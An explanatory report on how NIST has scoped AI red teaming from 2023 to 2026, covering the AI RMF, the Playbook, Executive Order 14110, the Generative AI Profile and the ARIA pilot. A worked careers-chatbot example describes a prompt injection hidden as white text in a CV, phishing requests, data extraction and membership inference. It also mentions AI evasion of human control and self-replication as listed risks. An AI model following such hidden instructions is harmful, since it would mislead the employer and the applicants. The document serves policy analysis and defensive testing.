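# How NIST Has Defined the Scope of AI Red Teaming, 2023 to 2026

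## 2023: A broad framework of harms and the first federal definition of AI red teaming

AI red teaming is structured testing in which people, sometimes with automated tools, deliberately try to make an AI system fail. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US Department of Commerce agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards, has described the practice in several documents since 2023, which differ on which failures a red team should look for. NIST does not regulate AI, and its AI guidance is voluntary.

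The term "red teaming" comes from military exercises in which a "red team" plays the enemy to help commanders find a plan's weak points before a real opponent does. Computer security specialists adopted the idea, and their red teams attack an organization's networks, with its permission, using the methods of real intruders. Attackers can exploit AI systems too, for instance by tricking a chatbot into revealing private data. But an AI system can also do harm when nobody attacks it, as when a hiring tool ranks qualified women below men. Should red teaming look for bias and social harm of this kind, or only for security failures?

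Both the narrow and the broad scope have supporters. *Offensive Security for AI Systems* (2025) groups red teaming with vulnerability assessment and penetration testing, the usual ways of probing a computer system for weaknesses, and says its purpose is to simulate real attacks so that defenders can prepare for them. This narrower scope is practical because the team has a definite opponent to imitate and can judge its success fairly clearly by whether it gets past the defences. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) argues that practitioners have fixed on technical vulnerabilities in generative models and neglected the social setting in which people build and use them. It says red teaming began as an exercise in strategic thinking and needs that breadth again. *Red Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025) makes a related case for public involvement, arguing that people outside the companies can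 bring their communities' concerns into the testing and hold developers to account for what it finds.

### Harms and measurements in the AI RMF

In January 2023, on an instruction from Congress, NIST published its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)*, which defines risk as a combination of an event's likelihood and the size of its consequences. Those consequences include harm to individuals, groups, communities, organizations, society, the environment and the planet. NIST also notes that a system can harm people who don't use it. For example, a lender's software may turn down a loan applicant who never uses the software.

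NIST judges a system by seven "trustworthiness characteristics". They are:

- validity and reliability: the system does the job it is meant for, and goes on doing it
- safety: it does not endanger people's lives or health, property or the environment
- security and resilience: it withstands attacks and copes with unexpected events
- accountability and transparency: people can get information about the system and its outputs, and someone answers for the results
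- explainability and interpretability: people can learn how the system reached an output and what that output means
- privacy: it protects anonymity, confidentiality and people's control over their data
- fairness: the organization keeps harmful bias and discrimination in check

The dispute over red teaming is mainly between security and fairness, which NIST describes differently. The common security concerns it lists are attacks: adversarial examples (inputs crafted to make a model err), data poisoning (tampering with a model's training data) and the theft of models or training data. It says bias may come from institutions and society, from unrepresentative samples and other statistical errors, or from how people interpret a system's output. NIST stresses that each kind can occur without prejudice or discriminatory intent, so a test designed around a simulated attacker could miss much of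 this bias.

One desirable characteristic in an AI system cannot make up for the lack of another. NIST calls both highly secure but unfair systems and secure but inaccurate systems undesirable.

The working part of the framework is a list of outcomes under four functions. GOVERN covers an organization's policies, responsibilities and culture. MAP covers the context of a system, including whom it may affect. Under MEASURE the organization assesses the risks that it has mapped, and under MANAGE it decides what to do about them. Each function has numbered categories and subcategories, and the second category of MEASURE matters most here, because it gives the main kinds of harm separate lines:

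- **MEASURE 2.6:** the organization regularly evaluates the system for safety risks and demonstrates that it can fail safely.
- **MEASURE 2.7:** it evaluates and documents security and resilience.
- **MEASURE 2.10:** it examines and documents privacy risk.
- **MEASURE 2.11:** it evaluates fairness and bias and documents the results.

A good result on security and resilience (MEASURE 2.7) does not replace an evaluation of fairness and bias (MEASURE 2.11). If an organization will not or cannot measure a characteristic, it should document the omission under MEASURE 1.1.

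NIST calls all of this testing TEVV, short for test, evaluation, verification and validation. It continues throughout a system's life. Designers check their assumptions, developers validate the model, deployers test how it works inside a larger product, and operators track errors and incidents once people use it. NIST warns that laboratory measurements may differ from the risks that emerge in real settings, so testing before release is not enough.

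AI RMF 1.0 does not use the term "red team", although NIST's companion material does. Two passages come closest. One extends resilience to adversarial use, abuse and misuse of a model. The other, MEASURE 1.3, lists as an outcome that independent assessors, or internal experts other than the front-line developers, take part in regular assessments. NIST meant the framework to be "outcome-focused and non-prescriptive". It specified the harms that organizations should measure and let them choose the method.

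The framework is compatible with both sides of the dispute over what red teams should look for. It allows red teaming to be limited to security failures, provided that other tests cover fairness, but it also allows red teams to probe for bias.

### Red teaming in the Playbook

NIST put its suggestions on method in the Playbook, an online companion to the AI RMF that lists voluntary actions for each subcategory. The Playbook mentions red teaming under at least three subcategories: GOVERN 4.1, MEASURE 2.7 and MANAGE 4.1. NIST plans to update the suggestions after it finishes its current revision of the AI RMF.

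GOVERN 4.1 concerns critical thinking and a "safety-first mindset" inside an organization. On its *Govern* page, NIST describes red-teaming as adversarial testing of AI systems "under stress conditions to seek out failure modes or vulnerabilities". The testers are outside experts, or staff who are independent of the people responsible for the system. NIST recommends red-teaming, along with model audits and separate lines of oversight, partly to guard against groupthink. NIST does not mention bias in this passage, though "failure modes" is broad enough to include biased output.

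The entries under MEASURE 2.7 are more specific. Winters and Fergusson (2023), in *Framing the Risk Management Framework*, sorted the Playbook's MEASURE actions for the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group. Three of the actions that they list under 2.7 involve red teams. An organization can count red-teaming activities among its security metrics, beside figures such as system downtime and "time-to-bypass". It can run red-team exercises under adversarial or stress conditions, to learn how the system fails and whether it returns to normal afterwards. And it can document the results, including the range of security conditions that the team tried. The methods for the other kinds of harm look rather different:

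| Subcategory | Subject | Some of the actions that Winters and Fergusson list |
|---|---|---|
| MEASURE 2.6 | Safety | Stress tests beyond known limits; tests that recreate the conditions of past incidents; "chaos engineering", which exposes a system to extreme conditions |
| MEASURE 2.7 | Security and resilience | Red-team exercises; security metrics; countermeasures such as authentication |
| MEASURE 2.10 | Privacy | Measures of how easily someone could identify a person in the data; monitoring for queries that isolate personal records |
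| MEASURE 2.11 | Fairness and bias | Fairness metrics for different groups; false positive and false negative rates; custom metrics that affected communities help to develop |

The security and fairness rows differ for a good reason. One successful attack proves that a defence has a hole. To show that a system treats a group worse, evaluators need rates over many comparable cases, because one offensive or unequal answer proves only that the system can produce it. The fairness metrics in the list provide these rates. Demographic parity, for example, compares how often different groups receive a given result.

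For MANAGE 4.1, which deals with systems already in use, NIST's *Manage* page suggests holding red-teaming exercises "at a prescribed cadence" and evaluating how well they work. A separate suggestion in the same list covers TEVV after deployment for validity and reliability, bias and fairness, privacy, and security and resilience. The red-teaming suggestion doesn't specify what the exercises should test, so a reader could apply it to any of these areas.

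Taken together, the three entries tie red teaming to security and stress conditions, and none ties it expressly to bias. They do not rule bias out, though, and supporters of a broader scope could draw on two other parts of the Playbook. Among the MEASURE 1.3 actions that Winters and Fergusson list is the use of separate testing teams, set up under GOVERN 2.1 and 4.1, for independent checks on AI systems in general. And under GOVERN 4.3 NIST concedes that standard testing has trouble identifying bias and discrimination. If so, open-ended probing by people who are looking for trouble might find cases that a fixed set of metrics would miss. NIST does not take that step under GOVERN 4.3, where it suggests in-house trials and testing before release. (NIST edits the Playbook online, and the *Govern* page now cites papers from 2024, so its present wording may not date from 2023 throughout.)

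### The definition in Executive Order 14110

On October 30, 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. Its official text, the Federal Register's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), contains a definition of AI red-teaming in section 3(d). The core of it is "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". Such testing often takes place in a controlled environment and in collaboration with AI developers. A second sentence adds that dedicated red teams most often do the work, using adversarial methods, and gives examples of what they look for:

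- "harmful or discriminatory outputs"
- system behaviours that are unforeseen or undesirable
- limitations
- potential risks from misuse of the system

The definition thus listed discriminatory output alongside misuse, a marked change for a term from computer security. In *AI Hacking in the White House's Executive Order*, the Center for Cybersecurity Policy contrasted the new definition with traditional ones, including an older one from NIST, which centre on imitating an attacker who tries to defeat an organization's security. It observed that the order's definition is clearly not limited to security.

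Section 4.1 of the order also gave NIST 270 days to produce guidelines that would enable AI developers, especially those of "dual-use foundation models", to conduct red-teaming tests. AI components of national security systems were excepted. The Federal Register text defines dual-use foundation models as large, broadly trained models that perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Its examples are helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. The same section required a companion to the AI RMF for generative AI, which became the Generative AI Profile of 2024.

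Another provision created a way for the AI RMF to become binding. Biden told the Department of Homeland Security to incorporate the framework, as appropriate, into safety and security guidelines for critical infrastructure, and told agencies to work towards making all or part of those guidelines mandatory.

### What the definition left open

The definition in section 3(d) supported the broad view by allowing a search for discriminatory outputs to count as red teaming, but it settled little else. The kinds of flaw it lists are examples, introduced by "such as", and are not ranked by priority. A company that only tried to extract weapons instructions from a model would have been red teaming under this definition, as would one that tested only for racial stereotypes. The definition also has no rule about which other tests a developer needs, so it left open whether red teaming for discriminatory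 outputs could replace the statistical comparisons suggested under MEASURE 2.11.

Readers of the order disagreed about whether red teaming had to be adversarial. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy concluded that it did not, because the order describes adversarial methods only as what red teams use "most often". Carnegie Mellon University's *Supporting NIST's Development of Guidelines on Red Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) makes adversarial methods part of the definition in its paraphrase. The difference affects which tests for bias count as red teaming. A systematic comparison of a model's answers about different groups could qualify if red teaming need not be adversarial. If it must be, testers have to try to provoke biased answers, and their results show how the system behaves when provoked.

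The definition also gave little detail about who should do the testing and what access they should have. In comments to NIST, the think tank IAPS (2024) urged the agency to recommend that developers give outside examiners adequate access to their systems and guarantee the examiners' independence. Section 3(d) mentions collaboration with developers but does not require independence, whereas the Playbook describes its red teams as independent.

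The order's reporting rule focused mainly on security. Under section 4.2, companies developing potential dual-use foundation models had to give the government the results of red-team tests based on NIST's future guidelines. Until those guidelines existed, the Federal Register text required the results of any red-team testing that a company had done on a short list of dangers: easier access to biological weapons for non-state actors, the discovery and exploitation of software vulnerabilities, the use of software to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication. Discriminatory output was not on the list. A section on equity and civil rights called for "robust technical evaluations" to help prevent discrimination, but it did not assign them to red teams. The eventual reporting requirements therefore depended heavily on how NIST wrote its guidelines.

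Officials at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency read the term with security in mind. Spring and Bawa's *AI Red Teaming* describes AI red teaming as a foundational component of safety and security evaluations and places it within the established practice of software TEVV. NIST's own glossary entry for *artificial intelligence red-teaming*, taken from NIST SP 800-218A, reproduces only the first sentence of the order's definition, which covers flaws and vulnerabilities, and omits the part about harmful or discriminatory outputs.

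The 270-day deadline was July 26, 2024. NIST's account of how it carried out the red-teaming task lists several products, including two it released that day. One was a draft on managing the misuse of dual-use foundation models, covering weapons, cyberattacks and deceptive malicious activity. The other was Dioptra, free software for measuring how attacks degrade an AI system's performance. Both concern the security side of the dispute. The account also lists ARIA, a "sociotechnical" testing program that NIST had launched in May to study AI systems in the conditions in which people use them.

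## 2024: The Generative AI Profile puts bias and security in the same exercise

On July 26, 2024, NIST published *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework: Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (AI 600-1), the companion for generative AI that Executive Order 14110 had required. The Profile applies the AI RMF to systems that produce text, images, audio or video. It describes twelve risks and suggests actions to address them, arranged by AI RMF subcategory. Eleven of the actions mention red teaming. The Playbook had connected red teams with security and stress tests, and the Profile extends their work to bias.

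### The twelve risks

- **CBRN information or capabilities:** easier access to knowledge about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- **Confabulation:** false content that a system presents with confidence
- **Dangerous, violent or hateful content:** including advice on self-harm or crime
- **Data privacy:** leaks and unauthorized use of personal data
- **Environmental impacts:** chiefly from the computing power that models need
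- **Harmful bias or homogenization:** stereotypes, worse performance for some groups or languages, and outputs that are too alike
- **Human-AI configuration:** people trusting a system too much or too little, or becoming emotionally attached to it
- **Information integrity:** misinformation and disinformation
- **Information security:** help for hackers, and attacks on the AI system itself
- **Intellectual property:** copying of protected works and exposure of trade secrets
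- **Obscene, degrading or abusive content:** including sexual images of children and of adults who did not consent
- **Value chain and component integration:** data, models or software from third parties that nobody has properly vetted

NIST limited the list to risks already supported by empirical evidence and left out speculative risks from more advanced future systems. Bias easily met that standard, with evidence that included image generators' tendency to underrepresent women and racial minorities in pictures of chief executives, doctors, lawyers and judges. The CBRN entry had weaker evidence. NIST reported research in which the language models of the time were little more help than a search engine in planning a biological attack. The twelve listed risks do not include evasion of human control, which the executive order had named as a danger of dual-use models.

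### The definition and the people who do the testing

NIST defines AI red-teaming in Appendix A.1.5 as a structured exercise that probes an AI system for flaws and vulnerabilities "such as inaccurate, harmful, or discriminatory outputs". The wording is close to the executive order's, but NIST added inaccurate outputs and dropped the sentence about dedicated teams and adversarial methods. This version does not require testers to imitate an attacker.

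The definition appears under the heading "structured public feedback", which NIST uses for methods that check whether a system performs as intended and help verify conventional measurements. The heading also covers participatory engagement, which means focus groups, small user studies and surveys, usually early in development. The third method, field testing, studies how people use and interpret a system's output in conditions similar to real deployment.

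Listing red teaming beside surveys and user studies widens its membership beyond security specialists to include people whose own background affects what they notice. NIST therefore tells organizations to follow the rules for research on human subjects, including informed consent and compensation. Under Action MS-1.3-003, the people conducting these exercises should also not be directly involved in developing the model. The label "public" is loose, though, because it would also cover a team of company specialists who did not build the model.

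NIST describes four types of team. A general public team consists of ordinary users who bring their own experience, and it can work better when it is large. An expert team consists of specialists in a field such as medicine, biotechnology or cybersecurity. A combination team combines the two and is useful when experts are hard to recruit. Its experts might correct or verify prompts that the public has written. In a "Human / AI" team, generative AI works with people, who may or may not be specialists. This can cost less than using people alone, and NIST notes that human-led and AI-led testing may elicit different harms.

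NIST says the quality of the results depends on the team's background and expertise, and it suggests a team that is diverse in demographics and disciplines. The team should also know the field and the social and cultural setting in which people will use the system. This advice makes the most sense for harms that outsiders have trouble recognizing. Almost any tester can tell when a chatbot has revealed a password, but testers who don't speak a regional dialect may miss an insulting stereotype in it.

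### The red-teaming actions

Each action has a code that starts with GV, MP, MS or MG, for one of the framework's four functions. The next two numbers give the subcategory, so MS-2.7-007 is the seventh action under MEASURE 2.7. NIST also tags each action with the risks it addresses.

| Action | What NIST suggests | Risk tags |
|---|---|---|
| GV-3.2-002 | Consider adjusting staff roles for large or complex systems, including roles in red-teaming | Human-AI configuration; information security; harmful bias |
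| GV-4.1-002 | Set policies for measuring risk in context, using exercises such as red-teaming | CBRN; value chain |
| MP-5.1-005 | Use adversarial role-play, red-teaming or chaos testing to find unforeseen failures | Information security |
| MS-1.1-006 | Monitor whether outputs are equitable, and seek feedback from affected communities through red-teaming or other means | Harmful bias |
| MS-1.1-008 | Define the uses and harms for which exercises such as red-teaming would help most | Harmful bias; CBRN |
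| MS-1.3-002 | Carry out evaluations, red-teaming or impact assessments with people who know or represent the context of use | Human-AI configuration; harmful bias; CBRN |
| MS-2.7-007 | Red-team for resilience against attacks on the system and against its abuse to attack others | Information security; harmful bias; dangerous content |
| MS-2.8-002 | Document the instructions that red-teamers or data annotators receive | Human-AI configuration |
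| MS-2.10-001 | Red-team for leaks of training data and of personal, confidential or copyrighted information | Human-AI configuration; information integrity; intellectual property |
| MS-2.11-002 | Measure bias, partly by red-teaming with counterfactual and low-context prompts | Harmful bias; dangerous content |
| MG-1.3-002 | Monitor how well risk controls work, for example by red-teaming or field testing | Human-AI configuration |

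Harmful bias has the most tags (six), followed by human-AI configuration (five), information security and CBRN (three each), and dangerous content (two). Value chain, information integrity and intellectual property have one each. Confabulation, data privacy, environmental impacts and obscene content have none.

The count shows that NIST meant red teaming to serve fairness as well as security. It cannot show that bias came first, because the tags apply to whole actions, some of which cover much more than red teaming. GV-3.2-002, for example, also deals with content moderation and incident response. Some of the tagging is also odd. MS-2.10-001 is entirely about privacy but lacks the data privacy tag, and MS-2.7-007 has a bias tag although it lists only attacks and abuse. No red-teaming action has the confabulation tag, although "inaccurate" is the first kind of output listed in the definition.

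The result also depends on the search term. MP-2.3-005 and MS-4.2-001 call for "adversarial testing" without using the word "red-teaming", and both have the information security tag. Including them raises the count for security from three to five, one fewer than the count for bias.

### One chatbot, three kinds of red teaming

Suppose a company puts a chatbot on its careers page. The chatbot answers applicants' questions, reads the CVs they upload and suggests suitable vacancies.

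Under MS-2.7-007, the red team acts as an attacker. One tester uses white text to hide an instruction in a CV for the chatbot to rate the candidate as outstanding. This is a prompt injection, an instruction hidden in material that the model reads. Another tester asks the chatbot to write an email in the company's style that would trick applicants into giving away their bank details.

Under MS-2.10-001, the team tries to extract information from the model. Testers ask for an earlier applicant's home address, or type in the opening lines of a real CV to see whether the model completes it from its training data. They may also try to work out whether a particular person's application was in that data, an attack called membership inference.

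MS-2.11-002 requires no attacker. Testers send counterfactual prompts, which are identical except for one detail. For example, a warehouse manager with six years of experience and two children might ask which jobs to apply for, once as Daniel and once as Danielle. Testers also try low-context prompts, such as NIST's examples "leader" and "bad guys", so the model has to fill in the missing details from its own associations.

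If the chatbot suggests management posts to Daniel and part-time clerical work to Danielle, the team has found something the company should investigate. The team does not yet know whether the name caused the difference, because a chatbot can give different answers to the same question. Testers would need to repeat both prompts many times, then try other names and jobs.

The company also can't tell from the finding how often applicants get biased advice. If a team writes 40 prompts designed to bring out stereotypes and ten succeed, the 25% success rate depends on the prompts as much as on the chatbot. Finding no biased answers is also weak evidence that the chatbot is unbiased. If one answer in a thousand is biased, a tester who sends 200 randomly chosen questions has about an 82% chance of seeing no biased answer. At the same rate, a chatbot that answers 100,000 questions a month gives about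 100 biased answers.

This is why NIST lists other methods under MEASURE 2.11, each of which supplies something that the red team can't:

- **Benchmarks** put the same fixed questions to every system or version, so the company can compare them. One of NIST's examples, Winogender Schemas, uses paired sentences that differ only in the gender of the pronouns.
- **Field testing** with members of different groups estimates how likely they are to meet biased content in ordinary use.
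- **Fairness metrics** apply when the chatbot feeds into a decision, such as who gets an interview. Besides demographic parity, which the Playbook already suggested, the company can compare interview rates among the qualified applicants in each group.

A fourth method is to sample real conversations after release and have people mark the denigrating content. One weakness of benchmarks is that a model may have seen the questions in training, and NIST asks organizations to document this.

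The red team is still useful, because somebody has to think of a harm before anyone can measure it. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), by Microsoft's AI red team, distinguishes red teaming from safety benchmarking on this basis. Benchmarks measure harms people have already thought of, whereas a red team can explore unfamiliar ones and help build tests for them. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) reports a similar view from Anthropic, which described red teaming as a qualitative approach that can precede automated, quantitative evaluation.

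NIST is less careful about the distinction in MS-2.11-002, which lists red-teaming as one way to "quantify harms". Counterfactual prompts could produce a meaningful rate if testers fixed a large, representative set in advance, but the exercise would then be very close to a benchmark. *Comparison requires valid measurement* notes that automated methods in general blur the line between red teaming and benchmarking, so it is unclear which of these methods count as red teaming.

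NIST also warns elsewhere in the Profile against reading too much into such results. Jailbreaking tests, in which people craft prompts to get around a model's restrictions, may not systematically assess whether the system is valid or reliable, and red-team results need additional analysis before they influence an organization's decisions, policies or risk management. In the careers example, that analysis would include checking whether Danielle's answer recurs under ordinary conditions before anyone rewrites the chatbot or declares it fair.

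### Is the definition too wide to be useful?

Critics had raised this objection to the executive order's definition before the Profile came out. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) examined six publicly reported exercises and 104 research papers, and found no agreement on what red teaming is for, who should do it, what access testers should have or what should happen afterwards. Testing before release reportedly lasted six to seven months in two of the exercises, while crowdworkers and event participants elsewhere had about 30 to 50 minutes per task. A company could truthfully say "we red-teamed the model" in either case. The paper concludes that treating red teaming as a cure for every risk "verges on security theater" because it reassures regulators without telling them much.

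Feffer and colleagues also objected to the choice of targets. They called a risk "dissentive" if people disagree about its definition or seriousness, as with hate speech, and "consentive" if nearly everyone accepts that the output is wrong in any context, as with leaked private data. Of the 104 papers, 69 dealt only with dissentive risks and 19 only with consentive ones. They thought this imbalance drew attention away from the harms that are never acceptable. This criticism gives some support to those who want a narrower scope, but the two categories don't match bias and security well. For example, a request for bomb-making instructions, a standard item in safety tests, counts as dissentive in their scheme.

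Many of those who advised NIST wanted it to be more precise about red teaming. In the public comments to the agency, Feffer and colleagues found companies, academics and civil society groups asking for a clearer definition. IAPS asked NIST to distinguish different types of red teaming, and experts convened by Carnegie Mellon University in February 2024 called for a functional definition with stated limits.

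NIST lists the paper by Feffer and colleagues among its references, and the Profile addresses part of their criticism. It distinguishes types of team, suggests recording the instructions given to testers, and treats red teaming as one of several methods. But it sets no common standard for what counts as a successful exercise or what a company should report, so two companies could follow it and produce results that can't be compared.

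The twelve risk categories raised a similar difficulty. In October 2024 the nonprofit Humane Intelligence and an undisclosed US government partner held a red-teaming exercise at CAMLIS, a conference on machine learning and information security. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak et al., 2025) reports that one of the exercise's two aims was to judge how useful AI 600-1 was. The organizers chose the testers from the 30 highest scorers in NIST's ARIA pilot, split them into two teams and had them attack systems from four owners under six risk categories. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* summarizes WIRED's reporting on an unpublished government study that appears to be this exercise. According to that article, the testers found some of the NIST categories too vague to be useful in practice.

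The critics' paper also gives some support to a wide definition. Feffer and colleagues wrote that in all six cases, red teaming revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. A definition restricted to known attacks might have excluded some of those discoveries. Feffer and colleagues accepted red teaming as a "big-tent idea" and proposed a list of questions to answer about each exercise's threat model, team, resources and criteria for success. An organization could adopt that list and still keep bias within the scope of its exercises.

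Several of the same researchers later proposed a firmer structure in *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025). They argue that AI red teaming should become a specialized branch of cyber red teaming, with realistic adversaries, formal rules of engagement and established procedures for disclosing flaws. Their main reason is that attackers exploit the weakest part of a system, whether that is the model or the ordinary software around it. They cite a review in which no paper on cyber red teams described an attack on an AI component, and no paper on AI red teams reported exploiting conventional software. They do not exclude social harms, and advise teams testing for psychological or social harm to consult psychologists or sociologists.

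Sinha and colleagues also present the opposing view that AI is fundamentally different from other software, and that a cybersecurity framework could impose the wrong structure while the field is changing quickly. They reply that even if the systems are fundamentally different, their vulnerabilities are not. This is convincing for the hidden text in the CV but less so for Danielle, who asked an ordinary question with no adversary involved. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) notes that the field's concepts still come largely from its adversarial origins, which may explain why cases like hers don't fit them well.

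### Public and community red teaming

A wide scope also affects who should take part, because people can disagree about which outputs are harmful. *Red Teaming in the Public Interest*, which draws on 26 interviews and observation of three public events, asks who gets to define problematic behaviour and whose interests the testing protects. If the developer alone decides, the red team can find only the kinds of failure that the developer already recognises.

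Kennedy and colleagues develop the argument from their work as organizers. They say that in-house teams may lack diversity and tend to prefer the developer's categories of harm to those that users would choose, and that general lists of risks need adapting to local norms. They cite an exercise with Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority in late 2024 that tested for multilingual and multicultural bias across nine countries and languages, which a monolingual team of security specialists could hardly have done. The exercise also produced data for new benchmarks.

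Large public events have practical weaknesses. Feffer and colleagues found that crowdsourced testers with little time concentrated on harms that were easy to produce, so more complex attacks could go untested. They also warned that "diversity" means little until an organization relates it to the risks in question. NIST's combination team, in which experts work on prompts from the public, is one possible remedy. Feffer and colleagues suggested giving a crowdsourced team open-ended instructions, more resources and help from subject experts, a combination absent from all six of their cases.

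Even a well-resourced public team usually starts work after a company has built the system. *Red Teaming in the Public Interest* criticizes public events for this, because participants miss the chance to influence the design. It still values the events, partly because they teach participants how these systems fail. In NIST's scheme, participatory engagement could provide some of the missing early input, since focus groups and surveys can take place before the system is finished. Job applicants might then tell the company that they don't want a chatbot suggesting vacancies at all, a view that no red-team exercise on the finished product would be designed to collect.

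Outside testers also have no power to stop a release. All six exercises that Feffer and colleagues studied found problems, but none led a developer to withhold its model. NIST suggests in MS-4.2-005 that organizations verify and document how they use the results of structured public feedback in their decisions, including whether to deploy, but it does not ask them to publish that record.

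## 2024 to 2025: The ARIA pilot tests red teaming beside two other methods

On May 28, 2024, two months before the Generative AI Profile came out, NIST launched its Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) program. In the pilot, NIST ran red teaming and two other methods on the same applications and scored the results on a common scale, so the results offer some evidence of what each method finds and misses.

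### Three levels of testing

ARIA has three "testing levels": model testing, red teaming and field testing. NIST's *AI Evaluations* (2024), an overview from the month ARIA launched, describes the strengths and limits of each.

In model testing, a script sends fixed prompts to an application to check that it does what its developer claims. This is the easiest level to run at scale. But a script can't reproduce a user's expectations or misunderstandings, so the results show little about how people will use or interpret the output.

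In red teaming, people try to make the application fail. NIST expected experts to find narrow harms by imitating malicious users, and it expected members of the public to gather data on more diffuse harms. Red teaming cannot show whether the same failures occur when people use the application normally.

In field testing, people use the application for an everyday task and then fill in a questionnaire. This level can show whether ordinary users notice a bad answer and what they would do next. For example, if a travel chatbot invents a ferry, a field tester may believe the answer and plan a holiday around it, whereas a red teamer who coaxed the chatbot into inventing the ferry already knows it is fictional.

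In the August version of *The NIST Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Pilot Evaluation Plan* (2024), Schwartz, Fiscus and colleagues wanted red teaming to establish whether people could induce an application to break its rules, and under what conditions. In their June version, *Draft NIST Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Pilot Evaluation Plan* (2024), they had also wanted to know how many violations red teamers could produce. The August wording suits the method better, because the number of violations depends heavily on the testers' skill and time.

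ARIA separates the three levels by how the tester behaves, so all three can test for the same harm. The 2024 overview gave "false, toxic, or discriminatory outputs" as examples of what red teams look for, but the glossary of the pilot report (NIST, 2025) names no harms. It defines red teaming as evaluating whether an application keeps to its guardrails when human testers use adversarial prompts or stress tests. A guardrail is a rule about what the application may tell a user and what it must withhold, and it can concern secrets, bias or plain facts.

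This definition covers a broad range of harms but is stricter than the Profile's about method. The Profile counts counterfactual prompts, such as Daniel's and Danielle's, as red teaming. In ARIA, a fixed set of such pairs would count as model testing.

### Three harmless scenarios

NIST did not want to run tests with real personal data, so it designed "proxy scenarios", which keep the way a person seeks information but replace the information itself. It had precedents for this. Since 1996, for example, it has tested speaker recognition as a general task instead of recreating the conditions of a bank's telephone line. ARIA's pilot used three scenarios, all in English:

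- **TV Spoilers:** the application discusses a television series without giving away the plot. Spoilers stand in for private, proprietary or dangerous information.
- **Meal Planner:** it suggests food that fits the user's diet, allergies, budget or preferences. This stands in for risks of personalization, such as harmful bias.
- **Pathfinder:** it gives factual travel advice. This stands in for the risk that a model confidently states something false.

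Pathfinder filled a gap in the Profile, where none of the red-teaming actions has the tag for confabulation.

The Meal Planner task became much simpler between June and August. In the June draft, Schwartz and colleagues wanted red teamers to carry out a security attack by corrupting the data used to fine-tune the application so that it performed worse. The scenario was about worse performance for some groups of people, so the draft treated unequal service as something an attacker causes. In the August version, red teamers had to talk the application into suggesting food that the user had ruled out. The plan by Schwartz and colleagues listed kosher and halal rules, allergies and vegetarian diets among the restrictions to target.

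An application can violate a guardrail by releasing prohibited content or by withholding permitted content. NIST instructed red teamers to try to cause both kinds of violation, for example by getting the TV application to reveal an ending or to refuse to name other shows with the same actors. A chatbot that refused every question about television would therefore fail the test, even though it would never reveal a spoiler.

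Both sides of the dispute over scope have reason to count refusals. A security team that records only leaks will favour the most restrictive system. Refusals can also be unfair, as when a meal planner answers questions about vegetarian cooking but refuses those about halal food.

### Who took part

Five organizations submitted seven applications, according to NIST's pilot report, *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, AI 700-2 (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025). Each application had to go through all three levels.

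NIST's script for model testing was short, with three prompts for TV Spoilers, eight for Meal Planner and five for Pathfinder. The Meal Planner prompts asked for Fourth of July hamburgers and hot dogs, then varied the request for a vegetarian, a budget under $50, someone with nut allergies and someone with coeliac disease. NIST kept this level short because it assumed that developers had already tested their models thoroughly.

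NIST worked with Humane Intelligence on an online red teaming contest in September and October 2024. Any US resident aged 18 or over could enter, and Kennedy and colleagues report that 457 people enrolled. The scores published in *Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025), a paper by NIST staff on the scoring method, draw on questionnaire answers from only 51 red teamers and 19 field testers. Under the August plan, the field testers were to be federal government volunteers, who are not a representative sample of the public. NIST hoped to have thousands of field testers once the program was fully running.

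The red teamers' questionnaire asked how many attacks they had tried, how many had worked and how much effort it took. It also asked whether their attacks had produced harmful output outside the scenario, which allowed for the exploratory side of red teaming. Mark Przybocki, a division chief at NIST, emphasised this side in GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*, saying that red teaming and field testing can reveal effects that nobody knew of beforehand.

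### How often the guardrails failed

Seven annotators judged 508 dialogues. NIST did not tell them which level each dialogue came from, although Schwartz, Waters and colleagues (2024) admit in *The Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Program Evaluation Design Document* that an attack is often easy to recognise.

Four of the annotators handled the question of whether the application had violated a guardrail. NIST gives two sets of results:

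| Answer | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 185 | 49 |
| No | 445 | 218 |
| Unable to determine | 111 | – |
| No verdict, because of the answer to an earlier question | 223 | – |

In the design document, calibration means a formal review in which annotators discuss difficult cases and settle their differences by consensus. In 49 of 267 decisions after calibration, or about 18%, annotators found that the application had released something prohibited, withheld something permitted, or both.

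That 18% pools three scenarios and three levels, so a pilot with more red teamers and fewer field testers could have produced a higher figure from the same applications. Like any red-team success rate, it does not measure how likely an ordinary user is to encounter a violation. The uncalibrated answers include 111 cases in which an annotator could not decide whether a violation had occurred, even though the rules concerned matters as simple as plot twists and nuts. Judging whether an answer demeans a particular group would probably be harder.

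### Working out the scores

NIST combines the annotators' judgements and the testers' answers in the Contextual Robustness Index (CoRIx), which runs from 0 to 10. Higher scores mean more risk. The red-teaming score for application A, a travel planner, shows how the index works:

1. Annotators' judgements on eight items average 3.52. The items include guardrail violations, out-of-date information and unnatural dialogue.
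2. The red teamers' own answers average 2.24. This comes from two items, successful attacks (1.98) and irrelevant output (2.50).
3. The mean of 3.52 and 2.24 is 2.88, the red-teaming score.

The overall score is the highest of the three level scores. Greenberg and colleagues state this rule, and the published figures for three of the applications follow it:

| | A: Pathfinder | B: TV Spoilers | C: Meal Planner |
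|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing | 0.72 | 2.29 | **6.30** |
| Red teaming | **2.88** | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Field testing | 2.36 | **4.29** | 2.80 |
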